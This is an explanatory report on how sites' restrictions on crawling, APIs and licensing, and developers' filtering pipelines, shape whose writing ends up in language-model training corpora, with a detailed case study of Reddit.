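# How platform restrictions on crawling and APIs change whose writing language models learn from

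## How public writing becomes training text, and how sites withhold it

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word of a text. It learns first from a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text that its developer gathers mostly from the public web. Developers measure a corpus in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the largest open corpora contain trillions of them. Much of that text is writing that people meant for each other, such as forum answers, news reports, reviews and social media posts. X, Reddit, Stack Overflow and many news publishers have restricted automated collection of text from their sites since 2023. A closure is any technical, financial or legal step a site takes to withhold its text from AI developers.

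Restricting access to a site's text raises three separate questions: whether the restriction keeps the text out of the corpus, whether keeping it out changes which people the corpus represents, and whether that change affects what models say when nobody steers them. A yes to one question does not guarantee a yes to the next, because a text goes through many steps between publication and a finished model.

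### From a forum post to a model

Suppose a tenant argues in a post on a public city forum that the city should cap rents. A crawler, a program that visits web pages and copies their text, may fetch the page. A developer may also download the post through the forum's API, an interface that supplies the platform's data to other programs.

The most important crawler for open corpora is CCBot, run by Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages. Common Crawl counts 2.16 billion pages in its October 2026 archive. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* page describes the archive as a sample of the web, with a random subset of pages from each site, so one crawl may miss the tenant's post by chance and the next may include it. Large AI companies also run their own crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot.

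The later steps are easiest to follow in Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, because the institute released its training text along with counts for each stage. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started with 104 Common Crawl archives, the last from the end of 2024, which together contained 252.6 billion documents. They first used simple rules to remove spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages in languages other than English, which left 38.8 billion documents.

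Most of those were copies, because crawlers revisit the same threads and other sites republish their contents. Deleting exact copies removed 67% of the remaining documents, and deleting near-copies then removed 23% of what was left. The team kept the most recently crawled document from each cluster of near-copies. Finally, the team cut repeated passages such as page footers, and 9.7 billion documents remained.

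Ettinger and colleagues then sorted these pages into 24 topics and scored each page's quality with a classifier, a small program trained to tell "good" examples (chatbot conversations and answers from a Reddit forum) from ordinary web text. To decide how much of each topic to include in training, they trained many tiny models on different blends, fitted equations that predicted test performance from the blend, and picked the blend with the best predicted average. Science, mathematics and software make up a far larger share of that blend than of the web. Within each topic, the team removed low-scoring pages and included high-scoring ones up to seven times. In one published example, the bottom 40% of pages are removed and the top 5% appear seven times.

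So our tenant's post might count seven times, while a blunt, misspelled reply beneath it might not count at all. Web pages supplied 76% of the 5.93 trillion tokens in the final mix, but only about a third of the distinct pages in the pool were included.

Pretraining on this mix produced a base model, which post-training then turned into an assistant. Between these stages, Olmo 3 also had two shorter ones, the first on selected, partly machine-written text and the second on long documents. Post-training used example answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, then rewards for good results. The forum's disappearance can affect what the assistant says only if the effect also lasts through post-training.

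Other open corpora also start from Common Crawl. They include DCLM, FineWeb (a filtered English corpus) and FineWeb-Edu (the subset of FineWeb rated as educational). *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) pooled DCLM, FineWeb-Edu and Olmo 3's web text with other sources, and found that duplicates made up 11.6% of the tokens, most of them shared among these three corpora. A site that never enters Common Crawl is therefore likely to be missing from all three.

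### Filters choose writers as well as pages

Any of these steps can exclude some writers more than others, even though none is defined in terms of groups of people. The best-known example is C4, a corpus that Google researchers built from a single Common Crawl archive of April 2019. They dropped every page that contained any word on a public list of obscene terms, originally made to keep a search engine's suggestions clean. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version that skipped only this step. They found that the list had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, which contained about a fifth of the tokens.

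Dodge and colleagues grouped a sample of 100,000 removed documents by content and found that the largely sexual groups made up only 31% of the sample. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law and politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. When the researchers read a small sample by hand, 22% of the documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" contained nothing offensive or sexual.

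Dodge and colleagues also measured which varieties of English the list removed, using a classifier that other researchers had built from 60 million tweets and census data. The list removed 42% of documents classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned English. The classifier detects dialect, not authorship, so a Black journalist's article in standard English would count as White-aligned. The results are still strong evidence about whose writing stayed in the corpus, but they are not evidence about model behaviour. Dodge and colleagues expected models to do worse on text from and about minorities, but did not test this by training models with and without the list.

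A learned quality score like Olmo 3's can't be inspected the way a word list can, so finding out which groups it disfavours takes a separate audit.

### What each kind of closure stops

The oldest way for a website to withhold its text is robots.txt, a file that lists which pages each crawler may or may not fetch. A site can ask Common Crawl to stay away entirely by naming its crawler, CCBot, followed by "Disallow: /". An asterisk in place of the name covers every crawler that the file does not name. Crawlers can choose whether to obey. In *RFC 9309*, the formal standard, Koster, Illyes and colleagues warn that the rules "are not a form of access authorization".

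Robots.txt seems to keep new pages out of the text collected by Common Crawl and the big AI laboratories' own training crawlers. For *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) set up two websites whose robots.txt files disallowed AI crawlers, then waited six months. Nine such crawlers visited unprompted and seven complied, including CCBot, GPTBot and ClaudeBot. ByteDance's crawler read the file but crawled the sites anyway. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) found lower compliance in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, which followed 130 self-declared bots across 36 university websites for 40 days. Compliance fell as the rules became stricter, though some violations may have come from other programs using a reputable bot's name. The sample also included search engines, marketing tools and other bots that weren't AI crawlers, which probably explains most of the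 difference between the two studies.

Robots.txt is still clumsy, because a site has to list each company separately. Google uses one crawler for both search and AI training, so a publisher who wants to allow only search must add a rule for "Google-Extended", which is not the name of an actual crawler. Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, a proposal to the internet's main standards body, would let a single robots.txt entry express "no AI training" to every company, though compliance would be voluntary, as it is with existing robots.txt rules. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI promised on 30 October 2026 to support the signal, with implementation to follow in the coming months. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic announced similar plans the same week, according to Cooper's *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026).

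A site can instead refuse to serve the page. Its server checks the user agent (the name a visiting program gives for itself) or the request's network address, and returns an error to unwanted visitors. Liu and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular sites first as an ordinary browser and then under the names of two Anthropic crawlers, and 14% of the sites turned the crawlers away. Only 35 of those 1,433 sites also named the two crawlers in robots.txt. Counts based on robots.txt, such as Longpre and colleagues' audit of 14,000 sites, will therefore miss most blocking of this sort. Scrapers can get around these blocks by using a false name or a different address.

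Network companies now do much of this blocking on their customers' behalf. Cloudflare, which handles traffic between many websites and their visitors, announced in July 2025 that it would block AI crawlers by default unless they had permission or paid (Cloudflare, 2025). Its *Introducing pay per crawl* describes a trial that lets sites charge crawlers for access instead of only allowing or blocking them. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) tested 10,000 sites and found that 7–15% used some form of soft block against automated browsers. The hosting provider, rather than the site's popularity, explained which sites did so. A small forum can therefore be left out of a crawl because of its provider's settings, even if its members never discussed blocking crawlers.

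Login walls go further, since visitors without an account never receive the text. They also hide it from search engines and casual readers, which is a serious drawback for a site that depends on traffic. API fees make bulk download through the API expensive, and request limits make it slow. On their own, these measures withhold little text, because a crawler can still read the same posts on the public pages.

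Contract terms and lawsuits let a site pursue a claim after its text is scraped, but they do not block the scraping program. *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping* (Ponsford, June 2026) reported that publishers were adding "search-only" contracts to their website terms and planned to invoice AI companies that scraped anyway, then sue those that did not pay. Publishers can also sue intermediaries. In a case covered by Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content*, the New York Times and regional newspapers accuse the software company Brave of selling scraped news to AI developers as training data. How much such claims are worth is unsettled. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, a US appeals court recently ruled against a defunct legal research startup and stressed that the case did not concern generative AI, but copyright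 lawyers expect its reasoning to be tested soon in AI cases.

### Copies already taken

Technical blocks only affect future visits. If the tenant's forum blocks CCBot in 2024, the copies from 2019 to 2023 stay in Common Crawl's archives, and a developer who builds a corpus from old archives, as the Olmo 3 team did, will still find them.

Getting pages deleted from Common Crawl's archive is hard. Its director, Skrenta (2025), writes in *Setting the Record Straight* that nobody can edit the archive files after publication without breaking them. On request, the organisation leaves pages out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools. This is hard to reconcile with what it has told some publishers. PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* reports that Common Crawl's lawyer assured a Danish rights group in December 2024 that about half of the group's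 material had been removed, although the content files show no changes since 2016. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, reports that a trade body for US digital publishers demanded in June 2026 that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' protected content and delete what it held.

Common Crawl (2025) now publishes the legal opt-out requests it has received, so that developers can drop those sites from their own corpora. A single entry covers more than 900 news websites. This is only a partial remedy, because developers are not obliged to consult the list.

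Text also remains available when other sites republish it. More than 340 US local news sites now limit access by the Internet Archive, a public library of old web pages. According to Techdirt's *internet archive* page, they do so because publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the archive.

### How withholding changes shares

Community composition means the shares of a corpus that different groups of people wrote. If a housing corpus draws 5% of its tokens from tenants' forums and 15% from landlords' magazines, those figures are part of its community composition. Closures change it only when some groups withhold more than others. Let group i hold a share sᵢ of the corpus and withhold a fraction bᵢ of its text. Its new share is

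sᵢ(1 − bᵢ) / Σⱼ sⱼ(1 − bⱼ)

where the sum runs over all groups. Take two groups with half the corpus each, and let the first withhold 60% and the second 10%. What remains is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 from the first and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 from the second. The first group's share falls from 50% to 0.20/0.65, or about 31%. Had both withheld 60%, the corpus would have shrunk a great deal and each would still hold half.

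The same arithmetic applies to filters, and it can be worked backwards to estimate what C4 contained before its word list was applied. Documents in African American English made up 0.07% of the finished corpus. Given the removal rates for each dialect, they must have made up only about 0.11% before the list removed any. The list removed a large share of them, but their measured share was already small, either because the crawl and earlier filters had missed them or because a classifier built on tweets seldom recognises the dialect in web pages.

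The formula is incomplete as a forecast because it leaves out old copies and republication, both of which lower the fraction of text that a group withholds. If half of the withheld text in the example survived elsewhere, the withholding rates would be 30% and 5%, and the first group's share would be about 42%. The formula also leaves out filtering and reweighting. A developer who fixes the share of political pages in advance will replace pages from newspapers that withhold their text with other political pages, or repeat the ones that remain, so the share of political text stays the same but the mix of people who wrote it changes.

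### What might change in a model

This report uses three terms to discuss whether any of this changes what models say, with rent caps as the example throughout. A contested question is one on which informed people disagree because of values, unsettled evidence or both, such as whether a city should cap rents. A stance is consistent support for or opposition to a policy, in a document or in a model's answers. The tenant's post has a stance, and so does a model whose answers favour caps however a user words the question. Default values are the priorities a model shows when nobody has told it which to adopt. For example, if asked simply to draft a housing plan, one model may put the security of current tenants first, while another may prioritise building new homes.

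Calibration has two meanings here. A model is factually calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the claims it makes about past rent caps with 80% confidence should be true. It is distributionally calibrated if the spread of its answers matches the spread of opinion in a stated population. If 60% of a city's adults support a cap, a model that answers many times as a randomly chosen adult should support it about 60% of the time. A model can be factually calibrated without being distributionally calibrated, for instance if it knows the research on rent caps well but gives the same opinion every time.

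## How much of the web has been closed to AI crawlers

The first large count of closures came from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers who study where AI training data comes from. Their paper *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 web domains behind three well-known corpora as they stood in April 2024. Sites that refused an AI crawler in robots.txt supplied about 5% of all the text in the corpora and at least 25% of the text from the largest sites. Sites whose terms of service forbade crawling or AI use supplied 45% of C4, one of the three corpora.

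All three figures measure the restrictions that sites requested. They give only partial evidence of whether closures keep text out of a corpus, because crawlers can ignore a request and old copies of the text still exist.

### How the audit counted

The three corpora all come from Common Crawl. C4 contains text from 16 million domains, RefinedWeb from 33 million and Dolma from 45 million. That is too many to check, so the team drew two samples. For the "head" sample, they took the 2,000 domains with the most tokens in each corpus and merged the lists, which left 3,950 domains. For the second, they drew 10,000 domains at random from those present in all three corpora. This sample probably leans towards better-known sites, since each domain had to pass three sets of filters.

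The team then used the Internet Archive to collect monthly copies of each site's robots.txt and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. They rated each site's robots.txt restrictions on a scale from no file, through bans on particular directories, to a ban on the whole site. A site's tokens counted as restricted only if it completely banned at least one of seven organisations: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl or the Internet Archive.

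Terms of service are harder to classify because they are written for lawyers. Longpre and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sort the terms into five classes, from an unconditional ban on both crawling and AI use to no ban on either. The model's precision and recall were both 0.89 on a sample of 100 sites that the researchers had labelled by hand.

The share of tokens in the three corpora that came from sites with a complete robots.txt ban rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5–7% by April 2024. In the head sample, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, depending on the corpus. Most of the increase came right after OpenAI and Google published crawler names that site owners could block. Liu and colleagues later estimated that the audit's software misread about 10% of robots.txt files, often by missing a ban, so the real rise may have been slightly larger. Longpre's team has since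 corrected the software.

### Why the three figures differ

The 5% and 25% figures apply the same definition to different sets of sites. Of the 2,000 largest sites, 26.5% had a complete ban, compared with 3.4% of the random sample, because large sites have more to protect and staff who can edit a robots.txt file. But the largest sites hold only part of the text. If they supplied a tenth of a corpus, and 25% of their tokens were off limits compared with 3% of everyone else's, the share of the whole corpus off limits would be 0.1 × 25% + 0.9 × 3%, or 5.2%.

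The 45% instead measures text under terms of service that restrict crawling. Many terms of service forbid automated collection of any kind, and many did so before anyone worried about language models. Terms that mention generative AI became common only in 2024. The amount of text under anti-crawling terms grew by 26–53% in the year to April 2024, so roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of it was already under such terms a year earlier. The estimate is also rough, since it extrapolates from a sample to millions of small sites. One version in the paper puts C4 at 43%, give or take 15 percentage points.

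Crawlers rarely take terms of service into account, so the 5% figure is the better guide to how much text a crawler that followed robots.txt would have lost in 2024. The 45% figure is closer to a measure of how much text might expose a developer to a legal claim.

### Why sites refused OpenAI most often

In C4's head sample, sites that refused OpenAI's crawlers held 25.9% of the tokens. The figure was 13.3% each for Anthropic and Common Crawl, 9.8% for Google's AI training, 4.1% for Meta and 1% for Google's search crawler.

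A robots.txt file has to name each crawler, so these differences partly reflect which names site owners know. Of the sites that refused at least one of the organisations, 91.5% refused OpenAI but only about half refused Meta or Cohere. Longpre and colleagues think owners mostly left out the smaller developers because they had not heard of them or could not keep the list current. Some owners also used the wrong names. On 4.5% of sites, the file banned "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", which Anthropic does not recognise as its own, but not its real crawler, ClaudeBot. OpenAI's competitors may therefore still collect posts that OpenAI cannot.

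### Which kinds of site closed

Annotators also labelled every site in the head sample, and 2,000 of the random ones, by purpose. News sites made up half of the largest 2,000, and forums and social media another 12%. In the random sample, 71% were the websites of organisations or individuals and 15% were blogs. The new robots.txt bans came mainly from news sites, forums and social media, with far more from news sites than from the other two. Longpre and colleagues expected crawls that respect the bans to shift from these sites towards company pages and online shops.

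This is early evidence that closures change the mix of communities, though the categories are coarse. "Social media and forums" groups a programming site with a parenting board, and the categories describe what a site does without identifying who writes there.

### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, fetched robots.txt files from the million most visited websites in August and September 2025. They found that 10.6% refused GPTBot completely, 9.5% refused CCBot and 9.1% refused ClaudeBot, while 4% refused Google's search crawler. Among the thousand most visited sites, 25.2% refused GPTBot. The rate was above 14% for news and entertainment, 9% for education and 4% for shopping. These are shares of sites and Longpre's are shares of tokens, so the two sets of figures cannot be read as a trend.

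Liu and colleagues followed 40,455 consistently popular sites from October 2022 to October 2024 and found that the share refusing at least one AI crawler had levelled off at 12–14% among the very largest, although Longpre's team had forecast a continued rise. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 sites dropped their bans on GPTBot, and many of them belonged to publishers that had just licensed their text to OpenAI, such as Condé Nast. According to *terms.txt* (2026), which cites Cloudflare's data, GPTBot is both the AI crawler that sites most often explicitly block and the one they most often explicitly allow. A missing ban may therefore mean that the owner has sold access or has never thought about blocking crawlers.

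Server blocks now appear to be more common than robots.txt bans. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (November 2026) tested how servers respond to eight AI crawlers and assistants. Servers blocked at least one of the eight on 32% of sites, while robots.txt banned training crawlers on only 13%. About half of the sites that blocked any of the eight blocked all of them. The 32% may be somewhat too high, because outside researchers have to send their test requests under the crawlers' names, and a server that also checks IP addresses might block those requests but admit the real crawler.

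### Who makes the decision

Cloudflare and its competitor Akamai handled traffic for 49% of the sites in the November study but accounted for 75% of the refusals. Sites behind Akamai turned away an unknown bot 32% of the time, which suggests they filter automated visitors in general. Sites behind Cloudflare turned away the unknown bot only 0.9% of the time, but 27% of them refused ChatGPT's page-fetching crawler, so their rules were aimed at AI.

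People seldom block AI crawlers when they have to change the setting themselves. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists who publish their work online, and 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Of those, 75% said after a short explanation that they would probably use it. The researchers also examined the websites of more than 1,100 professional artists, most of whom rent space from a hosting company. Squarespace, the most popular host, offers a single button that disallows AI crawlers in robots.txt, and 17% of the artists there had used it. On Carbonmade, a smaller host, 100% of the artists' sites disallowed GPTBot and CCBot because the company does this for every customer.

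Cloudflare's default now blocks AI crawlers on a much larger scale. In October 2024, when customers had to turn on AI blocking themselves, Liu and colleagues found it on at 5.7% of the popular Cloudflare sites whose settings they could determine. Since the July 2025 change, customers have had to turn it off. CJR's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Bots from Scraping Web Content Without Permission* (2025) puts Cloudflare's share of the web at about 20%. Cloudflare has also reported that more customers were blocking GPTBot, and that the crawler's reach fell from 35% to 29% of Cloudflare-protected sites within a year, even though it made many more requests.

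The commercial reason for blocking AI crawlers is lost visitors. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites Cloudflare figures from mid-2025, when Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor Google sent back. OpenAI fetched 1,700 pages per visitor, and Anthropic fetched 73,000.

In July 2026 Cloudflare announced that, from 15 September, a new default would block training crawlers and AI agents on any page with advertising but still admit search engines (The Next Web, *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline*, 2026). It would also block crawlers that mix search with training, unless their operators let site owners separate the two. The default applies to new sites and to free accounts whose owners have never changed the setting. It will therefore probably affect mainly small sites that depend on advertising, including independent forums and blogs, while similar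 sites without advertising stay open.

### Whether crawlers obey

Kim and colleagues found that whether a crawler obeys robots.txt depends partly on the rule. They put increasingly strict robots.txt files on one busy university website, each for two weeks. One file allowed most bots into only a single directory, and the last barred them from the whole site. The table gives the share of each crawler's requests that the rules allowed. Crawlers were always allowed to read robots.txt itself.

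| Crawler | Operator | One directory open | Whole site closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 31% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot | Apple | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | 0% | 3% |

GPTBot obeyed the total ban but not the partial one, so a site that tries to block only some of its pages may be less protected than one that blocks the crawler entirely.

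Applebot's result conflicts with the test by Liu and colleagues, in which the crawler obeyed robots.txt. Impostors using Apple's name could explain the difference, as could a delay in rechecking the file. On three other sites that Kim and colleagues monitored, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers rechecked robots.txt within a week. A crawler using an old copy would have appeared to disobey the file for much of a two-week trial.

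Programs that fetch a page because a chatbot user has asked about it obey robots.txt less often. Liu and colleagues found 23 such crawlers that outside companies ran for apps in ChatGPT's store. Twenty never checked robots.txt, and only one read and obeyed it properly. The assistants built into ChatGPT and Meta's products did obey it. According to *terms.txt*, Cloudflare caught Perplexity in August 2025 fetching pages from sites that had refused its crawler, under undeclared names and from changing addresses. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13% of AI bots' requests violated robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, four times the earlier rate. TollBit makes its money by charging bots for access, so it has an interest in the problem.

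Most of this fetching is done to answer users' questions, so it is weak evidence about what pretraining corpora contain. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that if a company trains on its users' conversations, a page that GPTBot could not collect may still enter the training data as part of a chat.

### Old copies and paywalled articles in Common Crawl

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured how much of FineWeb-Edu comes from pages that have since closed to Common Crawl. They sampled 25,000 addresses from each of its releases since 2015 and found that over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that, by August 2025, barred Common Crawl from those pages. All of that text is still in the corpus. They also scored samples of FineWeb automatically for educational quality, which does not measure whether the same people wrote the text. They found no decline in newer crawls, with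 9.7% of tokens since 2022 passing the threshold for FineWeb-Edu, compared with 8.3% before.

In November 2025 The Atlantic reported that Common Crawl's archive held millions of paywalled news articles and that AI companies had trained on them, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. Common Crawl replied that it does not go behind paywalls, log in to sites or use any method designed to evade restrictions, and it denied having lied to publishers.

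Both descriptions of the crawling can be true because many paywalled sites send the whole article to every visitor, then use a script in the browser to hide it from anyone who has not subscribed. A crawler that saves the page without running the script gets the full text without logging in. A publisher that wants to keep its text out of the archive has to withhold the article at the server.

The two sides also disagree about removal, largely over what publishers were entitled to expect. The trade body that wrote to Common Crawl in June 2026 represented publishers including the New York Times, the Associated Press and Bloomberg, and its demand covered paywalled articles already in the archive (Digital Applied, 2026). Another publishers' group, the News/Media Alliance, complained that some members' articles were still there more than two and a half years after they had asked for removal, according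 to Playwire's *Common Crawl Is an AI Training Pipeline*. Common Crawl replied that it had never described removal as instantaneous or complete, PPC Land reports.

### Proposed standards for permission and payment

Robots.txt lets a site choose which crawlers to admit but not what they may do with the text. Almost no sites have adopted earlier methods of setting limits on use. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found the "noai" tag, a request that developers not train on a page, on fewer than 0.2% of the sites they analysed. Publishers who want to opt out also face a confusing choice of methods. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, recommends thirteen techniques.

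The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which also standardised robots.txt, has a working group on a common vocabulary for stating preferences about AI use. The August 2026 draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), defines two uses, AI training and search. A site that allows search but not training would write "train-ai=n, search=y". If two statements about the same page conflict, the stricter one applies, though a licence agreement can override both.

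The training category covers only uses that change a model's parameters, so it does not apply to a chatbot that fetches a page to answer a question. The group removed contentious terms on AI output from the drafts, according to IETF meeting notes. It aimed to have a proposed standard by August 2026, according to IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page, but that month's draft still carried a warning that the group had not reached consensus. Even a finished standard would be voluntary, like the single "no AI training" entry that the large AI companies promised in late October to support.

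Really Simple Licensing, which launched in September 2025 with Reddit, Yahoo and Medium among its backers, lets websites set a price for the use of their content. A line in robots.txt points to a file of licence terms, which may require a fee each time a crawler fetches a page or a model uses it in an answer. Crawlers can ignore this line like any other in robots.txt, so developers have a reason to pay only if servers block their crawlers or they could be sued. Cloudflare can provide the blocking. In the November 2026 tests, 3.9% of the refusals were requests for payment.

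Cloudflare also has its own vocabulary, Content Signals, with separate entries for search, AI training and the use of a page as input to an AI system. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) notes that the company planned to add a Content Signals line to the robots.txt files it manages for customers. Many sites could then have a preference about AI training in their robots.txt files that their owners didn't write.

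## Reddit: from free archive to licensed data

Reddit's owners deliberately restrict access to the site's content and sell exceptions. The site consists of forums called subreddits, each with its own topic, rules and volunteer moderators. Members post links or text, comment on each other's posts, and vote posts and comments up or down. Each one's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes.

AI developers have trained models on Reddit posts. They have also used Reddit votes to choose which pages from other sites to train on, and used well-liked answers as examples of good writing. Closing access to Reddit cuts off new posts but has little effect on filters already trained on old ones, so Reddit can still influence which text goes into a corpus that contains none of its recent posts.

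### Votes that picked other people's pages

OpenAI built WebText, the training corpus for its 2019 language model GPT-2, from web pages that Reddit users recommended. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, wanted pages that people had found worthwhile, but hiring people to read the web would have cost too much. They instead collected pages linked from Reddit, using only links that had earned at least three karma, Reddit's name for points. This produced 45 million links posted up to December 2017, and just over 8 million documents remained after cleaning. WebText therefore contained the articles and blog posts that Reddit users liked, but little of what those users wrote about them.

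Reddit votes had a wider influence on the training data for GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) drew 22% of the training mix from a larger version of WebText, although it held only about 4% of the available tokens. They also trained a classifier to recognise pages resembling WebText, Wikipedia and books, and used its scores to choose pages from Common Crawl. A page could now be included because it resembled pages that Reddit users had upvoted, even if nobody on Reddit had linked to it.

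In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt a filter of this type and ran it on articles from US high school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to articles from schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas. This is direct evidence that such a filter changes whose writing a corpus contains, but Reddit's voters were only partly responsible because Wikipedia and books also shaped the filter.

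### Posts as text and as a model of style

Pushshift, an archive that copied Reddit through its API, let anyone download the posts in bulk. In *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset*, Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) counted 651 million submissions and 5.6 billion comments from Reddit's start in 2005 to April 2019.

The Allen Institute used Pushshift for the Reddit part of Dolma, its open corpus. According to *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024), this part runs from December 2005 to March 2023 and holds about 89 billion tokens, or 3% of the corpus. The team dropped comments under 500 characters, submissions under 400 characters, and comments with a score below three. This removed the quick exchanges that make up much of the site and left mostly long explanations and personal stories. The team also treated each remaining item as a separate document, so replies appear in the training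 data without the remarks that prompted them.

Reddit posts have also been used as examples of good text for filtering other web pages. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang et al., 2024), which introduced the DCLM corpus, trained a small classifier on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half ordinary web pages. The good examples were instructions and answers written for training chatbots, along with high-scoring posts from r/explainlikeimfive, a subreddit where people explain difficult subjects in plain language. The team then scored Common Crawl pages with the classifier and kept the top 10%. Models trained on these pages did better on standard tests than models trained on pages chosen for their similarity to more conventional references such as Wikipedia.

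The classifier favours pages from anywhere on the web that read like a patient explanation to a curious stranger, but it doesn't add Reddit posts to the corpus. It might give a tenant's account of a rent rise a high score if the account explained how the local rules work, and a low score if it was an angry paragraph addressed to neighbours who already know them. It is unclear how much this changes the balance between groups of writers, because that can't be determined from the classifier alone.

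Olmo 3, the model family whose pipeline the first section followed, has no separate Reddit source in its main pretraining mix, but Reddit answers from r/explainlikeimfive helped train its quality classifier. In the shorter stage after pretraining, about 6% of the tokens are multiple-choice questions that a language model wrote, taking the facts and topics but not the wording from Reddit threads.

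Some developers have used the votes in post-training too. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to predict which of two Reddit comments had the higher score, to prepare it to learn from people's ratings of a chatbot's answers. This lets voters influence a model's behaviour more directly than any pretraining filter does, but later training on paid raters' judgements may override much of what the model learned from the votes.

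### Prices, protests and licences

Reddit's API was free until 2023. In April of that year the company announced that it would charge heavy users, and its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said Reddit should not give its data to the world's largest companies for nothing. Reddit set the price at 24 cents per thousand requests. Apollo, a popular app for reading Reddit, made about 7 billion requests a month, so its bill would have been roughly $20 million a year. Its developer shut it down at the end of June. More than 8,000 subreddits went private in protest, most of them for two days. Reddit exempted some accessibility apps and moderation tools but kept the price.

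The fee was unaffordable for apps but small for AI developers. One request can return up to 100 posts or comments, so fetching all 6.25 billion items in Pushshift's 2019 count would take about 62.5 million requests and cost about $15,000. The contract terms were a bigger obstacle because they barred buyers from training AI models on users' posts without permission.

Reddit also cut off Pushshift in May 2023, then let it return as a tool for approved moderators only. Volunteers still share copies of the old archive and have added later months, so a developer willing to ignore Reddit's terms can still find the text. Researchers were affected sooner. *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (Goyal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) had no full year of comments available after 2022.

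Reddit then licensed its data to Google, which agreed in early 2024 to pay a reported $60 million a year, and to OpenAI, which signed in May. Both deals allow training on Reddit posts, according to Particle.news' *Reddit Pushes Low-Capex AI Strategy After Q3 Beat*. Before its stock market listing in March 2024, Reddit disclosed that it had signed data contracts that January worth $203 million in total, with terms of two to three years. Unless renewed, the last of those contracts will expire around January 2027.

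In mid-2024 Reddit changed its robots.txt to refuse every crawler it had no agreement with. New Reddit posts soon disappeared from Bing and several smaller search engines, while Google still showed them. In August 2025 Reddit began limiting the Internet Archive to its home page, saying that AI companies had been taking posts from the archive's copies. The archive can therefore record which headlines were popular on a given day, but not what people said about them.

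Licensing brings in only a small part of Reddit's revenue. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*, cites company results showing revenue of $895 million in the third quarter of 2026, including $847 million from advertising. The remaining $48 million, labelled "other revenue", was up 35% on the year before. This category includes premium subscriptions as well as data licensing, according to PPC Land's *Reddit reaches 116 million daily users with 585m revenue in Q3*, so licences brought in at most about 5% of the total. If Google still pays $60 million a year, it accounts for $15 million of the quarter's $48 million.

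Google matters to Reddit more as a source of readers. Reddit told shareholders in October that visits from search engines had fallen "meaningfully" and that, if this continued, its 130 million daily users could drop by a low-double-digit percentage before the end of the year. Investors were already worried in the summer about a dispute between the two companies, according to eMarketer's *Reddit posts 64% ad revenue jump, but Google dispute clouds outlook*. A site that depends on a search engine for visitors can't easily refuse it, even if the site thinks the licence fee is too low. The fall in visits may reduce Reddit's audience more than its supply of new text, at least at first, because people who arrive from a search mostly read, and posting requires an account.

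### The case against Anthropic

Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025. It alleges that Anthropic's bots copied posts to train its Claude models and visited Reddit more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said they were staying off the site. Anthropic disputes the claims.

Reddit cannot easily rely on copyright because its users own what they write and the company holds only a licence to their posts. It therefore brought five claims under state law: breach of its user agreement, unjust enrichment, interference with its servers, interference with its contracts with users, and unfair competition. The claim about users' contracts concerns privacy. Reddit promises users that they can delete their posts, and its licensees must honour deletions, but a company that scrapes the site has no such obligation.

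Anthropic moved the case to federal court and argued that the complaint was essentially about copying text. Federal copyright law displaces a state claim if the text is a type of work that copyright covers and the right claimed under state law is equivalent to one that copyright grants. If the argument had succeeded, Reddit would have been left trying to enforce copyrights that mostly belong to its users, and Anthropic could have relied on fair use, the copyright defence that has helped AI companies in lawsuits over books.

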